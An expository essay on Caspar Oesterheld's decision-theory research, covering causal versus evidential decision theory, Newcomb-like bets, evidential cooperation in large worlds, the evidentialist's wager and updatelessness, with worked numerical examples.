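# Caspar Oesterheld on evidential decision theory, cooperation and updatelessness

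## Causal and evidential decision theory, and Oesterheld's side in the dispute

Caspar Oesterheld is a decision theorist and game theorist with a PhD in computer science from Carnegie Mellon University. He now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to his profile from MATS, a programme in which he has mentored researchers.

In philosophy, decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. Much of the field agrees that a rational agent weighs the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The dispute that runs through Oesterheld's work is about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional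 on choosing it. The two theories give the same answer in most everyday decisions, but they can differ when a choice is evidence of something it does not cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it expected you to take that box alone.

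Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. A follower of EDT works out the chance of the million separately for each choice. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and does so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

A follower of CDT reasons that the million is either there or not, and that nothing done now can change it. If the probability that it is there is q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. EDT disagrees because it lets q vary with the option chosen, while CDT uses the same q for both.

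A Newcomb-like problem is a decision where your choice is evidence about something you care about but does not cause it, such as a prediction of your choice or the choice of a copy of you. Updatelessness is a separate idea that can be added to either causal or evidential decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have committed to before learning what it now knows.

Philosophers lean towards the causal answer. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. One-boxers point out that they end up rich. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that they do but denies that this settles the dispute. He argues that taking both boxes guarantees $1,000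 more than taking one, so in this set-up most rational people leave with $1,000 and almost all irrational people leave with a million.

### A bet that costs causal reasoners money

Schwarz's reply works because the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never hands money to anyone, but only gets less than he might have. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and his PhD adviser, Vincent Conitzer, set out to find a case in which a follower of CDT chooses to pay even though he could walk away and lose nothing. Such a case also matters more in practice than Newcomb's problem, because anyone able to predict a causal reasoner would have a motive to set it up.

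In their bet, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 into each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy B1, only B2 contains $3, and if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes do. Buyer and seller both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

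A buyer who follows CDT treats the contents as settled and asks how likely each box is to hold money. Let p1, p2 and p0 be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy B1, B2 or nothing. They add up to 1. B1 holds money with probability p0 + p2, and B2 holds money with probability p0 + p1. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys, expecting to gain at least $0.50.

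A buyer who takes his own purchase into account expects to lose money. Whichever box he buys, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted the choice and left that box empty. He therefore gets $3 with probability 0.25, which is $0.75 on average for a box that costs $1, so he loses $0.25 on average. A buyer who follows EDT makes this calculation before paying and buys nothing. The causal reasoner believes that the box is probably empty only after he has seen himself buy it, though he could have known in advance that he would come to believe this.

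The seller does not need to predict very accurately. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, and she makes about five cents per sale on average.

A causalist could object that the average loss of $0.25 is a loss only if one averages the way an evidentialist does, which is the point in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore added a version in which the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and puts the boxes on sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday, and he knows he will buy one. On Monday he treats that later purchase like any other uncertain event and calculates an expected loss of $0.25. Losing $0.20 is better, so he pays. He therefore loses $0.20 for certain, though he would have lost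 nothing by declining both offers.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The fault here lies in following CDT on Tuesday, because even someone who followed EDT on Monday would pay the $0.20 if he knew that he would follow CDT the next day.

### What causalists can say

The most natural reply is that the buyer can toss a coin, which puts him ahead on average if the seller cannot foresee how it lands. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that standard CDT never gives a buyer a positive reason to toss one. At best he is indifferent between the boxes, and a follower of CDT who breaks ties alphabetically remains exploitable. The seller can also watch for the coin and empty both boxes if she sees it. Randomising then causes a loss, so CDT rules it out. Some agents, such as a deterministic program whose source code the seller has, cannot be unpredictable at all. People are not much safer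 from prediction. By October 2020, one online rock-paper-scissors bot had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans and won 61% more often than it lost.

Other causalists let your beliefs shift as you notice what you are about to do. One version allows only ratifiable choices, meaning choices that still look best by CDT's standard once you know you will make them. No choice in this bet is ratifiable. If you know you will buy B1, B2 looks better, and vice versa. If you know you will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better. If you can toss a coin, buying each box with probability one half is ratifiable, unless the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, in which case there is again no ratifiable choice.

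A causalist may instead call the case unfair, or say it falls outside what the theory is for. Oesterheld and Conitzer admit that there is little to say in reply. But they note that the bet closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best, and that they still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents.

The Monday version draws a more pointed objection, because evidentialists also reverse their decisions over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidentialist would pay, before looking, to commit herself to taking one box, but after seeing the contents she takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede that an evidentialist who condemned every such reversal would be a hypocrite. They answer that in the transparent case she sees what the boxes contain before she chooses, so her choice stops being evidence about it, and that nothing comparable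 happens between Monday and Tuesday. That seems right, but it makes the Monday version an argument about which reversals are excusable, and the case against causal decision theory then depends more on the single sale on Tuesday.

The buyer can decline the bet and still be a two-boxer if he considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judges each option by whichever set is worst for it. Both purchases then look bad, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is $1,000 better on every set. The bet therefore counts against CDT in its usual form, with a single set of probabilities, but does not prove that one-boxing is rational. The authors accordingly call it a "devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT" and name imprecise probabilities as one possible repair.

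### Medical cases and the tickle defence

EDT has awkward cases too. The best known is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, so EDT seems to advise quitting, even though quitting would not prevent cancer. *Egan and Agents*, a defence of EDT, reports that philosophers usually think such medical cases favour CDT.

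Oesterheld had posted on these problems as early as June 2015, and in the 2017 paper he works with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A study finds many more fatal throat abscesses among people who chew gum. A later study finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew, and it reports these death rates:

| | Gene present | Gene absent |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% | 8% |
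| Does not chew | 99% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk of death both for people with the gene and for people without it. But if, say, nine in ten chewers have the gene and only one in ten abstainers does, about 81% of chewers die, compared with about 20% of abstainers. An agent who conditions only on whether it chews will therefore abstain and raise its own risk.

Oesterheld replies that the correlation in the medical cases arises because a gene influences the decision, whereas two similar reasoners correlate because they go through the same reasoning. He adds that one can therefore chew the gum and still cooperate with a copy, and that several decision theories recommend both. This reply protects his wider argument about cooperation, but it does not defend EDT itself.

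His other point, which philosophers call the tickle defence, does defend EDT. The people in the study presumably did not know that gum protects against abscesses, so if the gene made them chew, it probably did so by giving them a craving, or "tickle". An agent who has read the study and decides by expected value knows that it is acting on that calculation rather than on a craving. Oesterheld compares this to seeing a wet lawn when you already know that the sprinkler has been on, in which case the wet grass is no evidence of rain. Similarly, once the agent knows its own reasons, chewing no longer changes its probability of having the gene. Whatever that probability is, EDT then agrees with common sense and recommends chewing, which lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points with the gene and 3 without it.

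The defence depends on how the gene works, and Oesterheld says only that EDT "may" recommend chewing. If the gene affected the reasoning itself, so that carriers who read the same study were more likely to decide to chew, that decision would still be evidence of having the gene. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) still side with David Lewis's old charge that EDT has people managing the news instead of improving their situation. But they do not think Newcomb's problem shows this, since some rivals of EDT also recommend taking one box.

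### Learning from past rewards

Nobody observes what would have happened if they had chosen differently, so it is hard to see how experience could favour one decision theory over another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, considers an agent that doesn't try to settle which theory is right and instead follows what psychologists call the law of effect. When it faces a Newcomb-like problem, it takes the action that has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. Such an agent ends up doing what EDT prescribes.

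To see why, suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem many times against the 99% predictor, sometimes taking one box and sometimes both. Its one-box rounds will average about $990,000 and its two-box rounds about $11,000. Those averages estimate the expected payoff given each choice, which is what EDT maximises. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove. He presents it as a way to understand EDT, which people do not expect to fit that description, and to see what simple learning rules in AI would do in such problems.

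The record does not show that EDT is rational. Schwarz could accept every number in it and still say that the two-boxers chose correctly each time. A crude tally can also mislead, as in the medical cases. Suppose a person's oncoming migraines make her crave chocolate. She will find that the days she ate chocolate went badly, and she will give it up for no benefit unless she compares days with the same craving.

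Not every learner ends up at EDT. In an October 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld discussed regret minimisation, a common standard for learning algorithms, under which an agent should not do much worse over time than the best simple rule would have done in hindsight. He imagined two boxes, left and right. For each percentage point of probability that the agent puts on choosing left, the environment adds $1 million to both boxes, and it always adds one extra dollar to the right one. An agent certain to choose left therefore gets $100 million, while one certain to choose right gets $1. Oesterheld thinks the agent should choose left, but regret minimisation pushes it to the right, because the right box always holds a dollar more than the left.

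He has worked with Abram Demski and Conitzer on a learner meant to avoid this. Competing hypotheses each recommend an action and bid the reward they expect from it. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the learner plays this game against an exact copy of itself, a hypothesis that bids on exploiting the copy loses money because the copy defects too, so the learner settles on cooperation. The outcome is much less clear with learners that are not exact copies, and Oesterheld told Filan that in his own experiments they generally learned to defect.

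### How far he endorses EDT

Oesterheld has firmly and consistently rejected orthodox CDT. In 2017 he found the arguments against it "much more convincing" than those in its favour, but he wrote that his paper was impartial among the alternatives, since his proposal works under most of them. The 2021 paper calls EDT "the obvious candidate" for anyone who gives up two-boxing, but adds that other one-boxing theories avoid the losing bet just as well.

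In 2023 Oesterheld told Filan that one should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, and that he regretted how little theory there was to explain why in terms of learning. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, but so do some other theories. Functional decision theory, for instance, has an agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Oesterheld described functional decision theory and related updateless theories as not fully specified, especially when several agents interact.

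Oesterheld has not claimed that plain EDT is the finished theory. The 2017 paper argues for adding updatelessness to it. In September of that year, he published a post presenting naturalised induction, the problem of how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent, as a challenge for both EDT and CDT.

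## The 2017 proposal to cooperate with distant civilisations

In August 2017 Oesterheld published the paper for which he is best known in the field. He argues that people should give weight to the values of civilisations they will never meet, because doing so is evidence that those civilisations give weight to human values. He called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, but he and others now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

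### The donation game

The argument starts from a game that Oesterheld adapted from the writer and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with C or D. A reply of C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and a reply of D gives the player who sent it $5. The players cannot communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Hofstadter tells them that he picked them because they think alike about such problems.

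Whatever the others do, D pays the sender $5 more than C, so a follower of CDT sends D. If all 20 players do that, each gets $5, but if they all send C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. Hofstadter thought that the players should send C because people who reason alike will probably reach the same answer, an idea he called superrationality. When he ran a version of the game with 20 of his friends, 14 chose D and six chose C.

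Under EDT, the answer depends on how much you can infer about the other players' choices from yours. Let p be the probability that any given player cooperates if you do, and q the probability that they cooperate if you don't. Sending C is worth 38p dollars on average, and sending D is worth 38q + 5. You should therefore cooperate if p − q is greater than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. If p is 60% and q is 40%, C is worth $22.80 and D $20.20, so you should cooperate. If p is 55% and q is 45%, C is worth $20.90 and D $22.10, so you should defect.

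Oesterheld doubts that this matters much between people on Earth. They rarely know each other to be so similar, and they usually have other evidence about what the others will do, so their own choice adds little. They also tend to meet again, which gives them ordinary reasons to cooperate.

### From twenty players to a large universe

The threshold falls as the number of players grows. With a million other players instead of 19, you should cooperate if doing so raises each one's chance of cooperating by more than 0.00025 percentage points. Oesterheld therefore looks to cosmology for a setting with a great many players. Several leading theories imply that the universe extends far beyond what anyone can observe, perhaps infinitely, and so probably contains a vast number of civilisations. Some of their members presumably think about decisions much as we do.

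He gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can either add 1 unit to what she values, or add 100 units to what distant agents value by helping to build a society with art, science and happy lives. Far away, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world with plenty of art but also a lot of suffering, which she could easily relieve. Neither can affect the other's choice. But if they reason alike, each can treat her own decision to help as evidence that the other helps too, and if both help, both do better by their own standards.

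Oesterheld lists five conditions for such cooperation to work. The parties must care about the state of the world and not only about their own conduct or experiences. They must care about regions where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out roughly what the parties value, and be able to promote it. There must also be something to gain from a trade. If one ruler wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and both make them from the same steel at the same rate, there is nothing to gain, because whatever one gives the other is lost to the giver.

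He considers an idealised case in which n agents all make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit b for its own values, or a benefit c for each of k agents picked at random. If they all help others, each helper has a k/n chance of picking any given agent, so each agent expects to receive n × (k/n) × c = kc. Helping is better when kc is greater than b. An agent that could gain 5 for itself or give 2 to each of three others should therefore give, because it can expect 6 in return.

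On this calculation, an agent's own values have no priority over anyone else's. But the calculation assumes that everyone faces the same decision, that their choices match perfectly, that their goals neither help nor hinder one another, and that their gains can be measured on one scale. Oesterheld calls these assumptions unrealistic. When choices are less strongly correlated, helping must produce a larger benefit to be worthwhile. If two agents can each help the other and each is 80% likely to do what the other does, the benefit to the recipient must be at least five thirds of what the helper gives up.

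### Helping those who cannot repay

Ordinary cooperation depends on being repaid. ECL does not, because the agents you help need not be the ones whose help your choice is evidence of. Oesterheld illustrates this with a long line of players who don't know their places in it. Each can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person before them, but a player who gives has evidence that the person before them gave as well, and $5 is better than $2. (If the players know their places, the first has no reason to give, and the reasoning can unravel down the line.)

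This also separates ECL from what its proponents call acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate predict each other in detail and cooperate only if the other does. Nguyen and Aldred (2024) point out in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections & FAQ* that a party to such a trade usually wants to verify that the other side is cooperating, which is unnecessary in ECL.

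Oesterheld lets cooperators exclude only agents who don't reason this way at all, since every cooperator can adopt that rule without losing by it. He warns against narrowing the group further, because a player who reasons "everyone should cooperate except me" has evidence only that others are making the same exception for themselves.

### One compromise for everyone

Real cases are not symmetrical, so cooperators need a way to decide how much weight to give each set of values. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of what each of them values. He bases the weighted sum on a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every party does, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so an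 agent could even put all the weight on its own values.

He argued for impartial weights on the grounds that favouring yourself misses chances for both sides to gain. Suppose two agents in the same position can each take 10 units or give the other 12. If both count their own units at one and a half times the other's, both take the 10, since 15 is more than 12. If both count all units equally, both give, and each ends up with 12. He was "moderately confident" that for every biased compromise, some other arrangement would make someone better off and nobody worse off, but he admitted that he had no formal proof.

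In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a report he first wrote in 2018, Johannes Treutlein later supplied much of what was missing. He shows that the parties can avoid such waste only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. A compromise in which each party gives extra weight to its own values is therefore ruled out. The shared weights could still favour some parties over others, so the case for impartiality still needs an argument about fairness or about what the parties would accept.

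Oesterheld suggested that everyone should gain equally from the compromise, but he left open how to measure the gains. He rejected the simple method of scaling everyone's utility from 0 to 1 and adding up, because a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on those terms would devote half her resources to his wishes and get little back. He thought it more promising to scale utilities so that they all have the same variance. Treutlein argues against that too, because it can also leave a party worse off than no compromise. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, a standard answer in game theory, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. But it is unclear what "without a deal" means in ECL, where nobody negotiates, and some subgroups could do better by making a separate compromise.

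Even parties that agree on a compromise may not know what each of them should do. In another game adapted from Hofstadter, 20 people each learn that if exactly five of them reply to a letter, those five get a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. They all want five replies, but that doesn't determine which five should reply. If they all reason alike, the best they can do is each reply with probability one quarter, which succeeds about 20% of the time. Oesterheld suspects that most values raise few problems of this kind, because what happens in one part of the universe usually adds to the total value regardless of what happens elsewhere.

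### Whether the correlations are there

The argument needs agents who reason as we do but want different things. Oesterheld considers the objection that our decisions are evidence only about near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our values and so have nothing to trade. He replies that a decision theory can serve almost any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, for example, both reject purely causal reasoning but have very different values. The example shows that people with different values can hold similar views about decisions, but not how much one such person's choice reveals about another's. On that question Oesterheld offers an impression, and he says that firm conclusions are difficult while decision theory and naturalised induction remain unsettled.

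In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide what humans and early AI systems do.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose half of all agents share your values and half belong to another camp, and each agent can produce 1 unit for its own camp or 3 for the other. If your decision to help the other camp raises the chance that agents in both camps do the same by 1 percentage point, then for every 100 agents in each camp, your values lose 1 unit and gain 3. If it raises the chance by 10 points in your own camp and 1 point in the other, your values lose 10 and gain 3. A bigger universe multiplies the losses as well as the gains, so it doesn't solve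 the problem. Oesterheld raised the issue in 2017, asking whether cooperators would form clusters according to how strongly they correlate, but he left it to further research. It now looks like the most serious objection to ECL.

Another worry is that some agents might tend to do the opposite of what we do, so that our cooperation would be evidence of their defection. Oesterheld argues that if you learned that one randomly chosen agent had cooperated, you would surely raise your estimate of how many others do, if only slightly. He also expects evolution to produce few minds that reason as we do and then choose the opposite. Both arguments rest on plausibility, but he adds a mathematical one. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree, so the members of a large group cannot all be opposites of one another. With cooperation scored as 1 and defection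 as 0, covariance measures how far two agents' choices move together. For an average member of a group of 1,001 agents, the covariances with all the others cannot add up to less than −0.25, but they can add up to as much as 250. These limits are certain, but how much they support assuming positive correlation depends, as Oesterheld says, on how likely one thinks the different patterns are.

Oesterheld is less concerned about free riders. He supposes that the decisions of 99.99% of agents are not correlated with ours. If a billion other agents remain, and our cooperation makes each of them 1% more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. Free riders may benefit, but they do not reduce that number. Helping them also takes no extra effort as long as they share their values with cooperators, because the same act benefits both. If the help had to be divided among individuals,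 free riders would use up part of it.

He denies that this is chasing a tiny chance of a huge reward. Across a billion mostly independent decisions, he argues, a 1% effect almost certainly shows up somewhere. That seems right if the decisions are mostly independent, but these agents' decisions correlate with ours because they reason like us. If they all decide by the same argument, a 1% effect might instead mean a 1% chance that all billion change their decision and a 99% chance that none do.

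### Not knowing what they value

Oesterheld argues that our ignorance of what distant civilisations want doesn't justify pursuing only our own values, because we don't know how common those are either. If everyone on Earth wanted the same things, it might be reasonable to give little weight to any other particular set of values. But people disagree widely, so none of us has much reason to think that our values are typical. This is a good reply to the objection, though it doesn't make unfamiliar values any easier to serve. Oesterheld accepts that a value system we understand poorly will have less influence on what we do, even if it has a high weight in the compromise.

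Oesterheld thinks the study of evolution and culture can yield educated guesses about what distant civilisations value. Many species that evolved in societies probably care about cooperation and about how others fare, and very few care about the Bible or the United States. A rough guess may be enough if the values of evolved beings lie close together, because a slightly wrong guess could still benefit some other group of cooperators. If those values form small, widely separated clusters, a slightly wrong guess may benefit nobody. He has no evidence about which is the case. He considers it safer to do things that don't require this knowledge, such as making sure that better-informed successors will be able and willing to cooperate.

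### A wager for people who favour CDT

The proposal assumes that correlations of this kind should count in a decision, which followers of CDT deny. Oesterheld later worked with William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder, Carl Shulman and Treutlein on an argument aimed at altruists who lean towards CDT but are not certain of it. MacAskill came up with the central idea, which Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein had each found independently.

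In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem, again with a 99% reliable predictor. The guaranteed prize is one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the uncertain box holds ten doses or none. Under EDT, taking only the uncertain box saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8, while under CDT, taking both saves exactly one more life.

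Suppose you give EDT a 1% chance of being right and CDT 99%, and weigh what is at stake on each theory by those chances. The weighted stakes are 0.088 lives for EDT and 0.99 for CDT, so you take both boxes. EDT's stakes would have to be 11.25 times as large to change that. But other people, now or in the future, may face similar choices, and your decision is evidence about theirs. If taking one box makes each of them just 1% more likely to do so, 1,025 such people are enough to raise EDT's stakes that much. CDT's stakes stay the same, because you don't cause anyone else's choice. By one estimate, Earth alone could sustain 10,000 trillion future lives. An altruist should therefore usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

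The argument needs a common scale for the stakes. Similar comparisons between moral theories are notoriously hard, but MacAskill and colleagues think this one is easier because EDT and CDT value outcomes in the same way, so one can count lives saved on both. To the objection that this scale is biased towards EDT, they reply with a case in which an evil twin faces a similar choice at half the stakes and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes your good work. The twin halves the stakes on EDT but doesn't change them on CDT. The scale is therefore not biased in principle, but they expect such cases to be rare, so in practice the comparison would nearly always favour EDT.

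That makes the argument look fanatical, in the philosophers' sense that a tiny probability can determine what to do if the payoff attached to it is large enough. By the same arithmetic, someone who gave EDT one chance in a million would need about 11 million correlated people, still a tiny fraction of the estimate. The paper introduces hedging as a rule for cases in which one's confidence in the two theories doesn't differ much, but its main example uses credences of 1% and 99%. For an infinite universe, it concludes that any credence in EDT above zero is enough. Anyone who thinks such small probabilities should not determine what to do will want to limit the hedging, and the paper does not say where the limit would lie.

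The paper acknowledges other gaps. A person who is unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure whether to hedge, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. The paper calls this a major challenge and assumes that it has some solution. The argument also needs a way of ranking infinite totals, because in an infinite universe infinitely many people are saved whichever choice correlated agents make. One method the paper uses compares ever larger regions around the chooser, but it conflicts with the plausible principle that a world is at least as good as another if everybody in it is at least as well off.

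### What he recommends and what has followed

Oesterheld's practical advice is tentative. He suggests giving more attention to concerns that many kinds of agents are likely to share, encouraging people to reflect on their values and to hold more than one, and avoiding contests in which two sides cancel each other out. He also favours promoting ordinary cooperation on Earth. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The total rises from 2 if neither cooperates to 3 if one does and 4 if both do. A bystander with no interest in either player's goals would usually not care, but if she accepts ECL and thinks those goals are equally common elsewhere, she has a reason to persuade each player to cooperate.

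His top recommendation is to ensure that future superintelligent AI systems reason well about decision theory. Such a system could learn far more about other civilisations' values and work out the compromise itself. It could also drop the project if it found nobody to cooperate with. He has since sought money for this work on Manifund. The fundraising page, *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, describes a project with Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen, partly based at Redwood Research, to influence how AI systems reason about such decisions.

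Later theoretical work has mostly been about how large the gains would be and who could share in them. In one of Treutlein's examples, two kinds of agents divide their resources between their own values and the other kind's. The gains can fall roughly with the square of each kind's confidence that the other exists, so halving that confidence leaves about a quarter of the gain. They fall more slowly if the returns to spending on any one value diminish faster.

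The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists eight pieces that Lukas Finnveden published in 2023. Several deal with asymmetric cases, where the parties' positions differ. Others deal with AI, including whether we can benefit the values of distant AI systems and whether our choices are analogous to theirs. Oesterheld discussed ECL again in a 2025 interview on *The Filan Cabinet*, another of Daniel Filan's podcasts. The centre's predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute, did some of the early work, but the centre says that ECL "is not currently one of our research priorities".

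## Updatelessness: what committing in advance gains and costs, and which decision theory AI should have

Followers of either CDT or EDT can end up worse off for having learned something. In his 2017 paper, Oesterheld argues that they can prevent this by becoming updateless, which means acting as they would have committed to act before learning it.

### The argument from commitment

His first case, counterfactual mugging, involves Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never deceives them. Omega tells you that it will toss a fair coin. On tails, it will ask you for $100. On heads, it will give you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega asks for the money.

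Paying now gets you nothing, so if you act on what you now know, you keep the $100. Before the toss, however, committing to pay would have been worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, while planning to refuse gets you nothing however the coin lands. Oesterheld thinks you should make the commitment at any time before you learn the result, even if Omega has already tossed the coin.

Learning about other people's choices can leave you worse off in a similar way. Oesterheld imagines that you are about to post a C, for cooperation, in the donation game when a devious postal worker, who predicts almost flawlessly, tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your choice is now almost no evidence about theirs. You would get $2 with C and $7 with D, so you switch to D. Better news wouldn't change this, because D pays you $5 more whatever the others do. The postal worker tells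 every player what to expect, so they all have a reason to defect. If they all do, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they would get if everyone cooperated.

Oesterheld calls this "lack of knowledge is evidential power". If the players had all committed to sending C whatever they heard, the postal worker could only have predicted cooperation. A player who makes that commitment has evidence that the others, who reason the same way, make it too.

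Nobody can foresee every such problem, so Oesterheld's last step is a single general commitment to do, in any situation, what you would have committed to do before you received the information. This usually doesn't change what you do. If you bite into an apple and it tastes foul, you throw it away, as you would have planned to. The commitment makes a difference only in unusual cases like the two above.

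The argument is weaker for someone who first considers the problem after the coin has landed. Oesterheld says that an agent who had reasoned correctly all along would already have made the general commitment, and would therefore pay. He knew of arguments that even a latecomer should pay, but he considered them "not well-established" and relied only on the argument from commitment. The 2024 essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that you should commit to paying if you can do so in advance. But it says that a latecomer who already faces Omega's request should keep the money, because the world in which the coin landed heads doesn't exist.

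### What a causal reasoner would commit to

Followers of CDT also have reasons to commit, but fewer. Suppose Omega tells you that it will copy you atom by atom tonight, and that tomorrow you will play the donation game against 19 of these copies for a thousand times the usual payoffs. It also leaves you a manual on self-hypnosis. If you follow CDT and do nothing, you and all the copies will defect tomorrow and get $5,000 each. If you hypnotise yourself into cooperating before you are copied, you cause the copies to cooperate too, and each of you gets $38,000. CDT therefore recommends the hypnosis, but once the copies exist, it gives you no reason to cooperate with them.

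The same limit applies to a general commitment. Suppose a follower of CDT resolves at noon on Monday always to do what he would have committed to at that moment. In Newcomb's problem, he takes one box if the predictor studies him on Monday afternoon, because his resolution affects her prediction. He takes both if she studied him that morning, before he made it. People who work on these problems call the resulting theory son-of-CDT. It doesn't lead to cooperation with distant civilisations, because nobody copied their reasoning from his after noon on Monday. Oesterheld allows a partial exception if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, because the commitment would then cover branches of the universe that split off later.

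An evidentialist doesn't face this limit, because she will commit as long as the commitment is good news, whether or not the copies or predictions already exist.

### Fixing a compromise before knowing who gains

Updatelessness also affects how cooperating agents should weigh each other's values. In Oesterheld's example, two agents will each receive a remote control for a cake machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't yet know which. Agent 1 gets 2 units of utility from a portion of strawberry cake and 1 from a portion of vanilla, and for agent 2 these values are reversed. Each can either send himself one portion or send the other agent 1.2 portions. They can't communicate, but they reason identically about cooperation.

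Suppose the two flavours are equally likely. Without a compromise, each agent sends himself one portion and gets 2 if he is lucky with the flavour and 1 if he isn't.

They could instead wait to learn the flavour, then choose weights that make the compromise attractive to both. If the machine makes vanilla, they count agent 1's utility double, because he gets half as much from each portion as agent 2 does. A portion then counts the same whoever eats it, so each sends 1.2 portions to the other.

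The third possibility is to give both agents equal weight before they know the flavour, and to keep those weights after they learn it. Whoever likes the cake more then gets all of it, one portion from himself and 1.2 from the other agent.

| | Lucky with the flavour | Unlucky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights reset once the flavour is known | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
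| Weights fixed beforehand | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Both agents prefer fixed weights before they know the flavour. Once they know it, the unlucky agent gets nothing, though he could have had 1 without any compromise. Oesterheld concludes that they should commit to the fixed weights in advance.

He doubted that this would matter much for cooperation with distant civilisations, because nobody is likely to learn enough about the whole universe to know whether a compromise favours them. He still thought it important to persuade potential cooperators to become updateless before they came across such information. Doing so benefits the group, but anyone who already suspects that the compromise will go against her has less reason to become updateless.

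### Blackmail by good news

In the two-box bet, a seller profits from a follower of CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a case called XOR blackmail to show that someone can also profit from a follower of EDT. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs or lies finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. The letter explains all this and asks her for $1,000.

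If she follows EDT and updates on having received the letter, she pays. Given the letter, paying means there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, while refusing means there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. But nothing she does affects the termites. Suppose the chance of termites is 1%. A person who always refuses loses an average of $10,000 to termites. One who always pays loses the same amount to termites and also pays $1,000 in the 99% of cases where the house is sound, for an average total loss of $10,990. Before any letter arrived, an evidentialist would therefore want to commit to refusing.

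Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence doesn't help here, because an EDT agent who updates pays even if she knows exactly why she is paying. A CDT agent refuses because paying can't remove termites. An updateless EDT agent also refuses. The case therefore counts against EDT that updates, but it doesn't by itself favour updatelessness over CDT.

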